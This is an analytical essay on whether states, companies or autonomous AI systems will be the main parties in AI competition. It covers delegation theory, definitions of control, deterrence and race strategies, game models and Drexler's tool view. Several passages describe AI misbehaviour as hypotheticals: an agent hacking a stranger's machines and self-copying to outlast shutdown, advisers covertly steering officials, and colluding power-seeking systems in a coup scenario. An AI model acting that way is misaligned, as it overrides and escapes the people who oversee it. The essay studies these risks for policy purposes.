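# Who will be the main parties in competition over advanced AI: people and organisations using AI, or AI systems acting for themselves

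## What counts as a party, and what counts as control

Competition over advanced AI is the contest among states, companies and other actors to build the most capable AI systems and turn them into wealth, security or power. Most strategies for it assume a contest between people, such as the United States against China or one AI company against another, with AI strengthening each side. Others expect some AI systems to become competitors themselves. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider a state that reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and uses it to put itself above all other states. They add that if the system escapes control, it "might itself become the hierarch", or dominant power. In other views, people keep their official positions while AI systems make the decisions, or a handful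 of people alone command the systems.

The answer matters because the usual policy tools are designed to influence people. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) comes from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. It points out that deterrence needs an adversary who perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes course to avoid punishment. Generous, Cook and Pruet doubt that a capable AI system outside human control would do so, and they think sanctions, legal liability and even force might not work on it either. Treaties have a further weakness, because a government that has lost control of its own AI systems can't keep a promise to restrain them. Export controls on advanced chips may slow a rival country's laboratories, but they do nothing about a system already running on chips at home. Governments can also make the opposite mistake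 and blame a runaway AI system for an attack that a rival ordered, which lets the rival go unpunished.

### The test of a party

A party is an actor that pursues aims of its own in a competition and that the others must bargain with, deter or defeat. The test has four parts:

1. The actor has aims of its own.
2. It can act on them.
3. It holds resources that others cannot simply withdraw.
4. Others have to reckon with it when they make their plans.

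A state easily counts as a party, and so does a large company or a rebel army with mountains to retreat to. A defence contractor may have ambitions and skilled staff, but if the ministry can put it out of business by cancelling one contract, it doesn't have enough resources of its own to count. A village shop has aims, means and property, but it doesn't count because nobody outside the village needs to consider it.

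The test does not require consciousness. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use "entity" for whatever sets goals and "system" for whatever an entity uses to reach them. A thermostat is only a system, because a person chooses the temperature. A delivery company is an entity and its trucks and drivers are its system, though each driver is also an entity with smaller goals about routes and parcels. Companies count as entities although they feel nothing, and Chin and colleagues extend the term on the same basis to AI systems whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. They admit that inferring goals from behaviour is rather subjective for large, loose collectives. It is at least as subjective for machines, and much of the dispute about AI systems as parties is about how regular their behaviour must be before "aim" is the right word.

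The delivery company also shows that one actor can contain others. A state is a single party when it competes with another state, but its generals, ministers and technology companies are separate parties when they compete over who will run it.

Two kinds of actor come up often in the debate. An amplified organisation is a state, company or group of people whose abilities AI multiplies while people still set its aims. An autonomous AI system acts on aims that nobody with authority over it has set or would endorse, and those people cannot readily stop it. This is narrower than the ordinary engineering or military sense of "autonomous", which covers any machine that does its job without a person at the controls, even if somebody else supplies the aim. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, may work alone for days on a job its user gave it. It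 is then autonomous in the ordinary sense but not in the narrower one, because the user chose the job.

As instructions get looser, it becomes harder to tell whether a system is carrying out an aim or choosing one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows orders to the letter. Under implicit control, it interprets them with common sense. Under intention-based control, it infers what the person probably wants and does that. Under delegated control, it acts on its own estimate of what people would approve, without waiting for a command. Literal obedience is unsafe because a badly worded order produces a bad result, but giving the system more latitude to avoid this makes it harder to predict. Under delegated control,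 nobody has set the particular aim, so the definition of an autonomous AI system also depends on whether the people in authority would endorse the aim and whether they could readily stop the system. Software that diverts money to rent servers its owners do not know about and cannot shut off meets this definition, but software that orders spare parts before anyone asks does not.

### Formal and real authority

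When one party does work on another's behalf, economists call the first the agent and the second the principal. Managers are agents of shareholders, and a lawyer is an agent of a client. This causes problems because the agent usually knows more than the principal and wants something slightly different. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Their examples are all human. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. They also remark that a president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

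Their model shows how this comes about without any trickery. A superior and a subordinate are looking for a project. She finds out what the possible projects are worth with probability $E$, he does so with probability $e$, and each can raise the chance by working harder. Her favourite project would earn her $B$. His favourite would earn her $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blind would probably be worse. With $g(E)$ for the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

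$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E).$$

The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability $(1-E)e$, although he has no right to decide anything.

The superior keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals its return, $(1-\alpha e)B$. Without a subordinate, that return would be $B$. If the subordinate has an answer 95% of the time ($e = 0.95$) and his favourite project is worth nine tenths of hers ($\alpha = 0.9$), it falls to about $0.15B$. A sensible superior will then do little checking, and she will do less as her subordinate gets better. Aghion and Tirole list other circumstances that reduce checking: the superior has too many matters to handle, decisions are urgent, or several superiors must all agree before any of them can intervene.

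The argument about human subordinates extends easily to AI systems. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, reaches a similar conclusion using a formal theory of business strategy. The more credible a strategist is, the less it gains from formal control, because people follow its advice anyway. Gans presents the work as a thought experiment and assumes that an AI strategist is strong where data are rich, so the result gives no evidence of how boards or cabinets behave. But it suggests that an AI system could come to control a good deal without anyone granting it legal power.

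Two assumptions in the 1997 model fit AI systems poorly. The first is that the superior knows $\alpha$. For an AI system, this would roughly mean knowing the extent of its misalignment, the gap between what it pursues and what its developers or users want it to pursue. An uninformed superior cannot infer the size of that gap from the system's advice. The second assumption, made in the basic model, is that the subordinate never proposes anything that would leave the superior worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole observe that where harmful projects are possible, she can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her information that rules them out. A superior who fears disaster therefore keeps some leverage, provided that she can verify what the subordinate tells her.

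### What control consists of

Control over an AI system means being able to set its aims, know what it is doing, and correct or stop it. An owner may have some of these abilities without the others. They may set an aim carefully but never learn how the system pursues it, or watch every step but be unable to interrupt it. Being able to stop the system is also of little use to an owner who doesn't know when to do so. Chin and colleagues define control more generally, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they describe achieving goals as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.

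The EU's AI Act treats several of these abilities separately. Article 14 lists the ability of human overseers to interpret a high-risk system's output, to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. It also includes awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking, which a stop button does not address.

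Stopping an AI system also usually has drawbacks. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which a subordinate may start a project without approval and the superior can halt it only through a burdensome process, such as impeachment or a hostile takeover. The superior steps in only when the damage from the project outweighs the burden of stopping it. A government that had come to run its tax collection or air defence through an AI system would face severe disruption if it switched the system off, so it might keep a working switch for years without using it. A controller also needs enough capacity to counter the disturbances it meets, a principle Chin and colleagues take from cybernetics. One operator with one switch can control one machine, but may not be able to control ten thousand copies in several countries. Control therefore depends heavily on who holds the model weights, the numbers that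 make up a trained AI model, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Official definitions of loss of control differ. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single laboratory that could not reliably control one of its models could arguably meet that definition. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, requires systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". For deciding who the parties are, it is useful to set the threshold near the Report's and say that control is lost only when no person or organisation can correct or stop a strategically important AI system. If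 a thief copies a model's weights, the developer loses control of that copy but the thief gains it, so this threshold is not met. The theft adds a human party to the competition, not an AI one. Chin and colleagues make the general point that control is always relative to someone and to some level of goals.

Control is also distinct from alignment. Uuk and colleagues call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues what its developers intend. They hold that this is sufficient for control but not necessary, since good enough safety measures might contain a system with the wrong aims. So a misaligned system that is securely contained is still not a party. People who expect AI to remain a tool can argue that it will be aligned or that safety measures will contain it, and evidence against one argument does not refute the other.

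### Four cases

| Case | Aims of its own | Can act on them | Resources others cannot simply withdraw | Others must reckon with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that picks targets within its orders | No | Only on its commander's | No | With its commander |
| A trading program | No | Only on its firm's | No | Yes, in its market |
| An AI adviser whose minister always agrees | Unclear | Only through the minister | In law no, in practice perhaps | Yes |
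| An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computers to finish a task | Assigned end, unapproved means | Yes | While it keeps its access | Yes, at least the victim |

The drone is the easy case. It may select and strike a target faster than any officer could follow, but that is autonomy in carrying out a task. If it hits the wrong building, the injured side will hold the commander's government responsible, and rightly, because the way to change the drone's behaviour is to change that government's mind.

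A trading program moves prices, so competitors study it and regulators worry about it. But the firm gives it the aim of making a profit and supplies the money, and the exchange can disconnect it. A faulty program can still ruin its owner before anyone reacts. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

The minister is a harder case. She signs everything and could refuse any of it. If the adviser faithfully serves her aims, it works like an excellent civil service, and foreign governments face the same party as before, only better informed. If its advice leans steadily towards something neither she nor anyone else chose, she has lost the real authority and kept only the formal authority. Negotiators from other countries would then have more reason to study the adviser than the minister. Whether the adviser counts as a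 party depends mostly on its resources. The minister can legally dismiss it tomorrow, but she has little practical ability to do so if her department can no longer draft a budget without it. The test gives no clear answer here, which is some reason to treat purely formal authority as a separate category instead of classing it under "tool" or "competitor".

The two halves of "aims" differ in the break-in, because somebody assigned the task but nobody assigned the intrusion. Presumably nobody responsible would have endorsed it either, though AI agents did commit real intrusions in the summer of 2026. If the operator notices and ends the process, the agent was a dangerous tool, and the victim has a claim against whoever ran it. But if the agent has copied itself onto the stranger's machines and carries on there after the operator ends the original process, it is acting on an aim that nobody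 in authority endorses, with resources that they cannot withdraw. It then meets the definition of an autonomous AI system, even though its ultimate goal is still the mundane task it was assigned. An AI system could therefore become a party by persistently pursuing a small goal, if it had enough resources.

### Three doctrines, and two views they leave less distinct

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect advanced AI to do. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Some adherents expect this by about 2030. According to the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and either dies out or is left permanently powerless. According to the replacement doctrine, AI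 takes over much human work without upsetting the basic order of states and markets. In the terms used above, the main party is an amplified organisation under the dominance doctrine and an autonomous AI system under the extinction doctrine. Under the replacement doctrine, the main parties are governments and firms, as they are today.

The dominance and extinction camps differ over whether humans will keep control of a superintelligence. They largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. Amadori and colleagues report that both camps even agree that a superintelligence built before the alignment problem was solved would outmanoeuvre every human effort to contain it. They differ in how optimistic they are that a robust solution will arrive in time. Their disagreement is therefore mostly technical and narrower than the rhetoric suggests.

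The categories overlap, as Amadori and colleagues say themselves. Their paper cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the dominance doctrine because he has written that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable advantage. It also cites him under replacement for an essay on the benefits of AI, yet he has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at between 10% and 25%. The categories are therefore better for sorting claims than people. The paper is also a work of advocacy, since it ends with a call for urgent international coordination.

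Two views deserve more room than this scheme gives them. One is that a few people could end up ruling. Amadori and colleagues treat this as part of the dominance doctrine, as a doubt about whether a state that wins the race would remain stable. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could subvert any political or military authority in a "snap coup", and an engineer might prepare for this by building a hidden backdoor into the system. In that case the technical problem of control has been solved, since the system does what somebody tells it to do. But the party is a small group rather than the country that won the race, and the safeguards that would have helped are those that govern who may give the system orders.

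The other is authority that is only formal. The extinction doctrine includes it in a list of ways to lose control, alongside escape and manipulation, as "gradually handing it over". Some researchers call a broad version of this gradual disempowerment. The International AI Safety Report, as Uuk and colleagues describe it, distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions because competitors do or because they trust the machine, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. In the active kind, AI systems work against oversight. Uuk and colleagues leave passive loss of control out of scope, so the 19 studies they assess bear only on the active kind. Tests for deception or self-copying would detect no problem with an honest, obedient AI adviser whose advice the minister always takes.

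## Race and deterrence strategies that treat states as the parties

Governments plan mostly for competition with other governments, with good reason. States have armies and territory. They also have power over the private companies that build the leading AI models, because they write the laws those companies work under and their police can enter the companies' buildings. One American proposal would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, to channel AI chips into a single national project.

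AI also depends on resources that states are used to controlling. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A government can expand its own supply of each and try to degrade a rival's, and the paper cites Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as an example.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that fear drives states to compete, because states have no higher authority to call on for help and each must guard its own relative strength. A rival's rapid rise therefore alarms them even if the rival means no harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI to increase this fear by turning capital into labour. A country with enough chips could run a vast workforce of AI agents, so its strength would depend less on population and more on computing power.

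This case is strong, but it treats AI as something a state has. Clancy and Naugle define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and they propose to measure it by the domestic share of its computing power and frontier models. That measure would reveal dependence on foreign suppliers, but a country whose home-built systems ignored its orders would still get the highest score. Clancy and Naugle state that they assume AI becomes an instrument of national power, and they accept that people can reasonably dispute this. If the assumption is wrong, their totals of national computing power include machines that the nation cannot direct.

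### Winning outright

In the boldest race strategies, a state seeks a decisive strategic advantage. The usual argument for how it could gain one starts with AI systems taking over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A state that reached this point three months before its rival would be ahead by two and a half years of progress at the old pace when the rival got there.

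The leader would next turn its research advantage into weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of success. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the nuclear deterrent, for example by exposing the submarines that carry nuclear missiles or by shooting down any missiles a rival launched in reply. The winner could then use or threaten force to shut down every other advanced AI programme and keep its lead permanently.

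Any of these stages could fail. Research might slow for lack of chips or energy, and a laboratory with an excellent design for missile defence would still have to wait for factories to build the interceptors. A further assumption is that the lead would be permanent. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, lists this separately from the claim that AI can speed up AI research.

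Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, would arrive by 2027. In his view, a lead of only months might then be decisive, even against a nuclear-armed opponent. He proposed that the United States get clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology, and the United States would share its peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

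Aschenbrenner assumed that somebody would control superintelligence when he wrote that "whoever controls superintelligence will quite possibly have enough power to seize control" from forces that lack it. If nobody controls it, the deal with China also fails, because Washington could not keep its side. Aschenbrenner knew about the problem, having worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI. His essays describe reliable control of systems much smarter than humans as an unsolved problem, which he thought solvable but easy to get badly wrong during a rapid burst of progress.

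In *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to lead in AI and hoped they "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". He called the hopeful outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. This strategy assumes that the AI systems will serve the democracies that built them. If they do not, a lead only means that democracies lose control of AI before other states do.

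Amodei's later writing gives this danger more attention. In 2025 he suggested that democracies with a clear lead could use part of it to understand what goes on inside AI models before building much stronger ones. In a January 2026 essay he put AI systems acting against human wishes first among five kinds of danger, though he still opposed selling advanced chips to China. On this view a lead gives time for safety work, but this helps only if the leader slows down, and a leader who fears being overtaken has a reason not to.

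### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, think that trying to win outright is a mistake. They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state begins a project that could give it a strategic monopoly, most likely by letting AI systems carry out AI research without people.
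2. Its rivals find out. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.
3. The rivals conclude that the project threatens their survival whether or not it succeeds. If the state keeps control of a powerful system, it can dominate them. If it loses control, the system endangers everybody.
4. They threaten sabotage. The mildest measures are stealing model weights and quietly spoiling training runs. Open cyberattacks on power and cooling come next, then missiles against data centres, then threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.
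5. The state cannot protect the project at a bearable price. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. One deep underground could take three to five times as long to build and push the total bill into the several hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get at it.
6. The state expects to lose the project before it is finished, so it doesn't start.

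One determined rival is enough to threaten a superintelligence project. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement of the same case, gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting superintelligence first but might threaten to sabotage someone else's.

This strategy is unusual because its third step does not assume that the winner controls its system. In fact, Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people start fully automated AI research at full speed with today's safeguards, "losing control is highly likely and the default". They worry that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of this. For comparison, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit on acceptable risk at three in a million. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*,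 from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a misaligned American superintelligence would be no better for China than an American victory, because it could disempower both countries.

Control matters again at later stages, however. Sabotage can stop a system only while the saboteurs know where it is running. Once it has copied itself to other machines, destroying the original data centre will not stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that after one powerful system gets loose "there may be no wrestling back control". Their remedy for that case is nonproliferation, in which states keep chips and dangerous model weights away from reckless people. This is a preventive measure, and it gives a government little to do after a system has escaped.

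They also hope the standoff will eventually give way to a slow programme of automated AI research, supervised by several states with little tolerance for risk. This assumes that the supervisors can steer the research. The safeguards they describe include AI systems that inspect one another's code and AI systems that invent better safeguards, because human review would slow the work to human speed. If the inspecting systems are unreliable, the states could agree fully and still all lose control of the AI they are supervising.

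Another difficulty is defining the threshold for a bid for AI dominance, which may look like ordinary business until quite late, whereas a nuclear launch is easy to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues list this among the problems that have no tidy technical solution. They suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that examine a site and report only whether it complies, so that no secrets leak. This would help, but both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, and the standoff began because they lacked that kind of trust.

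A government might be unwilling to bomb a nuclear power's data centres over a project that might not work. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that missiles are probably unnecessary, since cyberattacks can do a lot of damage and training runs are unpredictable enough for the victim to mistake sabotage for bad luck. This makes sabotage safer for the attacker but weakens it as a deterrent, because a state that blames its own engineers doesn't know it has been warned. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing that every side's readiness to attack be common knowledge. A state could then know that rivals will interfere in general, even if it can't prove any particular case. But covert sabotage may only delay a determined state, and stopping its project could require open attacks, which are the hardest to threaten credibly.

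Other strategists would rather not depend on such threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by making its AI industry harder to disable. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues instead that faster AGI development could make the world more stable. All three proposals are mainly about rival states. If an AI system became the opponent, assurances to Beijing would do nothing to restrain it, though better-protected infrastructure would still help, as it would against any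 attacker.

### The race as a game

Game theory is useful here because modellers must put a value on losing control. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, which they play once, both would grow fastest by cooperating, but they sabotage each other and end up poorer. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, but in this game the two states carry it out. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

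Another RAND model shows where the balance tips. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two countries a choice between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. A country that keeps to the baseline against a faster rival still comes first with probability $x$, which is below one half. If either country speeds up, both pay a shared cost, here written $d$. Speeding up is then the better choice, whatever the other does, when

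$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > d.$$

If the faster country has an 80% chance of coming first, and first place is worth 100 more than second, mutual caution becomes stable when $d$ is above 30, although mutual racing remains stable too. In a version with many rounds, cooperation is easier to keep up while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the countries have more to gain from the rounds before it arrives.

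The shared loss $d$ covers everything from new weapons of mass destruction to an uncontrolled AGI. In this model, the first country still receives the prize $A$, minus $d$, even if the AGI is uncontrolled.

A small illustrative game removes the prize when control fails. Two states each decide whether to race or restrain themselves. A state that races alone wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. The winner keeps control of its system with probability $c$. Winning is worth 100, losing 0 and joint restraint 60 to each state. Loss of control costs both of them 200, whoever built the system. The expected payoffs are:

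- racing alone: $100c - 200(1-c) = 300c - 200$
- both racing: $50c - 200(1-c) = 250c - 200$ each
- restraint against a racer: $0c - 200(1-c) = 200c - 200$

| Chance that the winner keeps control | Racing alone | Both racing | Restraint against a racer | Both restrained | Best reply to a restrained rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 60 | Race |
| 0.95 | 85 | 37.5 | -10 | 60 | Race |
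| 0.80 | 40 | 0 | -40 | 60 | Restrain |
| 0.50 | -50 | -75 | -100 | 60 | Restrain |

At $c = 0.95$, a state does better by racing whatever the other state does. It gets 85 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 37.5 instead of -10 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 37.5 each, although each would get 60 if both held back.

At $c = 0.8$, a state that trusts its rival to hold back gets 60 by holding back too and only 40 by racing. Racing becomes the better choice against such a rival once $c$ exceeds about 0.867, where $300c - 200 = 60$. Below that point the game resembles a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they expect the others not to cooperate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* draws a similar contrast for nuclear weapons, where building them may be a prisoner's dilemma but using them is, under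 some assumptions, a stag hunt.

Trust is possible below the threshold but not guaranteed. If a rival is already racing, a state does better by racing too at every value of $c$ above zero, because the damage from losing control falls on both states anyway. At $c = 0.8$, a state should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, while at $c = 0.5$ a chance of about 19% is enough. Overconfidence can also lead to a race. If both governments believe that $c$ is 0.95 when it is really 0.8, both race, and each has an expected payoff of 0 instead of the 60 it would have got from mutual restraint.

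The threshold depends on invented payoffs. If losing control is assigned a loss of 1,000, it rises to about 0.964. It also rises if joint restraint is worth more, as it would be if Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on AI strategy, is right that advanced AI will greatly increase the gains from cooperation. At a value of 90 for joint restraint, the threshold is about 0.967.

The game has no companies, third state, sabotage, inspections or second round. Both states have the same chance of keeping control, and that chance does not fall when they hurry, though hurrying is the main reason to fear a race. The game also leaves out the possibility that a state might keep only partial control, or that a few officials might hold it. The most important omission for the question of who the parties are is that the AI system never makes a move. Losing control is treated as a chance event. A system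 that was a party could wait until both states depended on it, or persuade each of them that the other was about to cheat, and $c$ would then depend partly on its choices.

### Futures with and without states in charge

RAND has also published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which describes eight possible futures. The paper sorts them by whether one actor or several lead the development of AGI, and by who gains power from it. The team revised the futures after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts.

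| Future | Main parties | Assumption about control |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies, against China and Russia | Governments and developers make AGI reliable |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China | Each state can use its AGI, but rivalry gets in the way of safety |
| The Wild Frontier | States, companies and non-state groups | Patchy, with some systems malfunctioning dangerously |
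| The Corked Bottle | The United States and China, both evading a treaty | In doubt, after an accident has frightened everyone |
| The New '90s | The United States with its companies | Alignment succeeds |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China, ahead of the United States | AGI is loyal to the regime |
| The AGI Coup | A coalition of AGI systems | Control fails |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China and the United States, close to war | Not the issue, since fear of the rival's lead drives events |

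States are the main parties in six of the eight futures. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and spreads widely, so states have to deal with many newly powerful groups, but people still direct most of the competition. AI systems become the dominant party only in The AGI Coup. These counts don't show how likely each outcome is, because Pavel and colleagues chose the futures for their impact.

The assumptions behind these futures are more informative than the count. Pavel and colleagues introduce both groups of futures as cases in which actors develop AGI and "retain control" of it, and they fully drop that condition only for the coup. They acknowledge that control is a significant assumption in the first future and warn that an uncontrollable AGI could be a large risk to the United States. In Authoritarian Advantage, they suggest that AGI could solve an old problem for dictators, whose subordinates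 tell them what they want to hear, because it would be loyal and "presumably truthful". If it is not truthful, the dictator would still formally make the decisions, but the AGI would in effect control them.

In the AGI Coup scenario described by Pavel and colleagues, rivalry between human parties leads to AI systems becoming a party themselves. Companies and armed forces start by racing to adopt AGI, and the cautious ones fall behind. Hasty development then produces systems that seek power and coordinate with one another, and they become so essential that people can't switch them off even after noticing that something is wrong. For this to happen, AI systems must develop goals that conflict with human interests, oversight must fail to catch it, the systems must be able to collude, and together they must be strong enough to overthrow governments. Pavel and colleagues find the last condition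 hard to assess and do not try to describe how a takeover would work.

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity needs two interdependent things to benefit from AI: a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability among competitors to make building that possible. Stability protects agency because a government that expects to lose a race next year is unlikely to pause to test whether its AI systems obey it. Stability also depends on people keeping their agency. For example, the United States and China have both said that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but such a statement reassures a rival only as long as the humans who made it are still in charge.

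## The argument that very capable AI can remain an instrument

Race and deterrence strategies mostly assume that AI systems will serve whoever owns them. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that they can. He describes a future in which AI services outperform people at every task, including developing new AI services, though none of the systems needs lasting aims of its own. If he is right, people and their organisations will still be the main parties long after AI has surpassed human ability.

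### Drexler's premises

Drexler starts from the claim that intelligence is a resource and need not take the form of a creature. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent synthesis of his essays, he argues that software separates learning, acting and pursuing goals. People do all three as single beings, so they naturally imagine "the AI" doing the same. But developers can train a model, freeze it so that it no longer changes, and run copies of it in thousands of different jobs. His standard example in the 2019 report is translation. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is only to translate the text it is given, and greater intelligence would not extend that job.

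His next premise is that animals and AI systems are selected for different things. Animals that failed to protect themselves left no descendants, so evolution made self-preservation basic to every creature we know. Developers select models for how well they perform tasks, and a model's survival is not part of the training objective. Drexler accepts that AI systems can represent and pursue goals, but he regards this as a skill they apply to a task, not as the principle that organises them.

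The tasks given to AI systems can be limited in time and budget. A system that has to finish a design by Friday for a fixed sum gains nothing from acquiring a second data centre, and developers who want cheap, fast results will tend to weed out such detours. Many researchers expect trouble because almost any open-ended goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Drexler agrees that this follows for open-ended goals. He thinks AI research, though, also divides into limited tasks. One system can search for better model designs while others prepare data or run tests, so AI can speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself.

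Large projects then need an organisation to join the pieces. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, calls this an agency architecture. Competing AI models propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from other AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan within budgets and deadlines, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people. Human institutions already work roughly like this, and they put people on the Moon even though nobody understood the whole spacecraft.

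Drexler concludes that high capability does not require a system with lasting aims. He claims that such aims depend on design choices, and that people can get the benefits of very capable AI without making those choices. He does not say that a system with lasting aims is impossible, or even unlikely.

### How it would work for a power grid

Drexler's examples include building a factory and developing a drug. A national power grid is a harder case, because it takes years to build and then must run continuously.

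| Stage | Who proposes | Who chooses | Who executes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | An AI system that interviews utilities and residents | Parliament | A model that turns the targets into a technical specification | Engineers, and a second model that looks for forgotten needs |
| Network design | Planning models from several developers | The energy minister | Design tools that produce detailed drawings | Critic models that simulate storms, sabotage and breakdowns |
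| Construction | Scheduling models | Managers at the grid company | Purchasing agents and human contractors | An auditing system that compares invoices with site inspections |
| Operation | Models that draft rules for balancing supply and demand | The regulator | Automatic controllers | Independent monitors that alert human operators |

Suppose the planning models produce five designs for the network, and the cheapest runs both main lines through one valley. A critic model identifies that a single landslide would black out the capital, so the minister picks a more expensive design. The agent that buys transformers then receives a list, a budget and a delivery date, but it cannot change the route. If it overspends, the auditing system alerts the managers, who can replace the agent. After the first winter, the grid company asks for new proposals, as originally planned. Drexler thinks correction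 need not meet resistance because revision is already part of the plan.

Drexler accepts that the controllers act faster than any person could in what he calls tactical decisions, including missile defence and financial trading. Strategic decisions are slower, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He therefore expects senior officials to keep their authority, since they would gain little by giving it up.

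An adviser could still steer the minister, and Drexler's answer depends on what the adviser's developers reward. Let $a$ be the probability that she accepts a plan and $V$ the plan's value once accepted. A planning model rewarded for results has an expected score of $aV$, which it can raise by making the plan more persuasive. If the model instead receives a score of $V$ on the assumption that she accepts, persuasion adds nothing. But somebody has to estimate $V$ for plans that nobody carried out, and a persuasive plan may impress that person too. Drexler also warns that competition for customers may favour appealing advice over good advice.

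The minister's choice also conveys very little information. Picking one of $n$ proposals supplies at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 2.3 bits for five designs. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* set out an earlier version of the scheme, and a reader replied that even a choice among four billion proposals would supply only four bytes, while a serious proposal contains kilobytes. The reader suggested many rounds of feedback instead. Drexler's scheme allows this, but it would take much more of the minister's time. With a single choice from a shortlist, nearly everything about the grid comes from the planning models, and her control depends heavily on the critics.

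### Whether the parts would act as one

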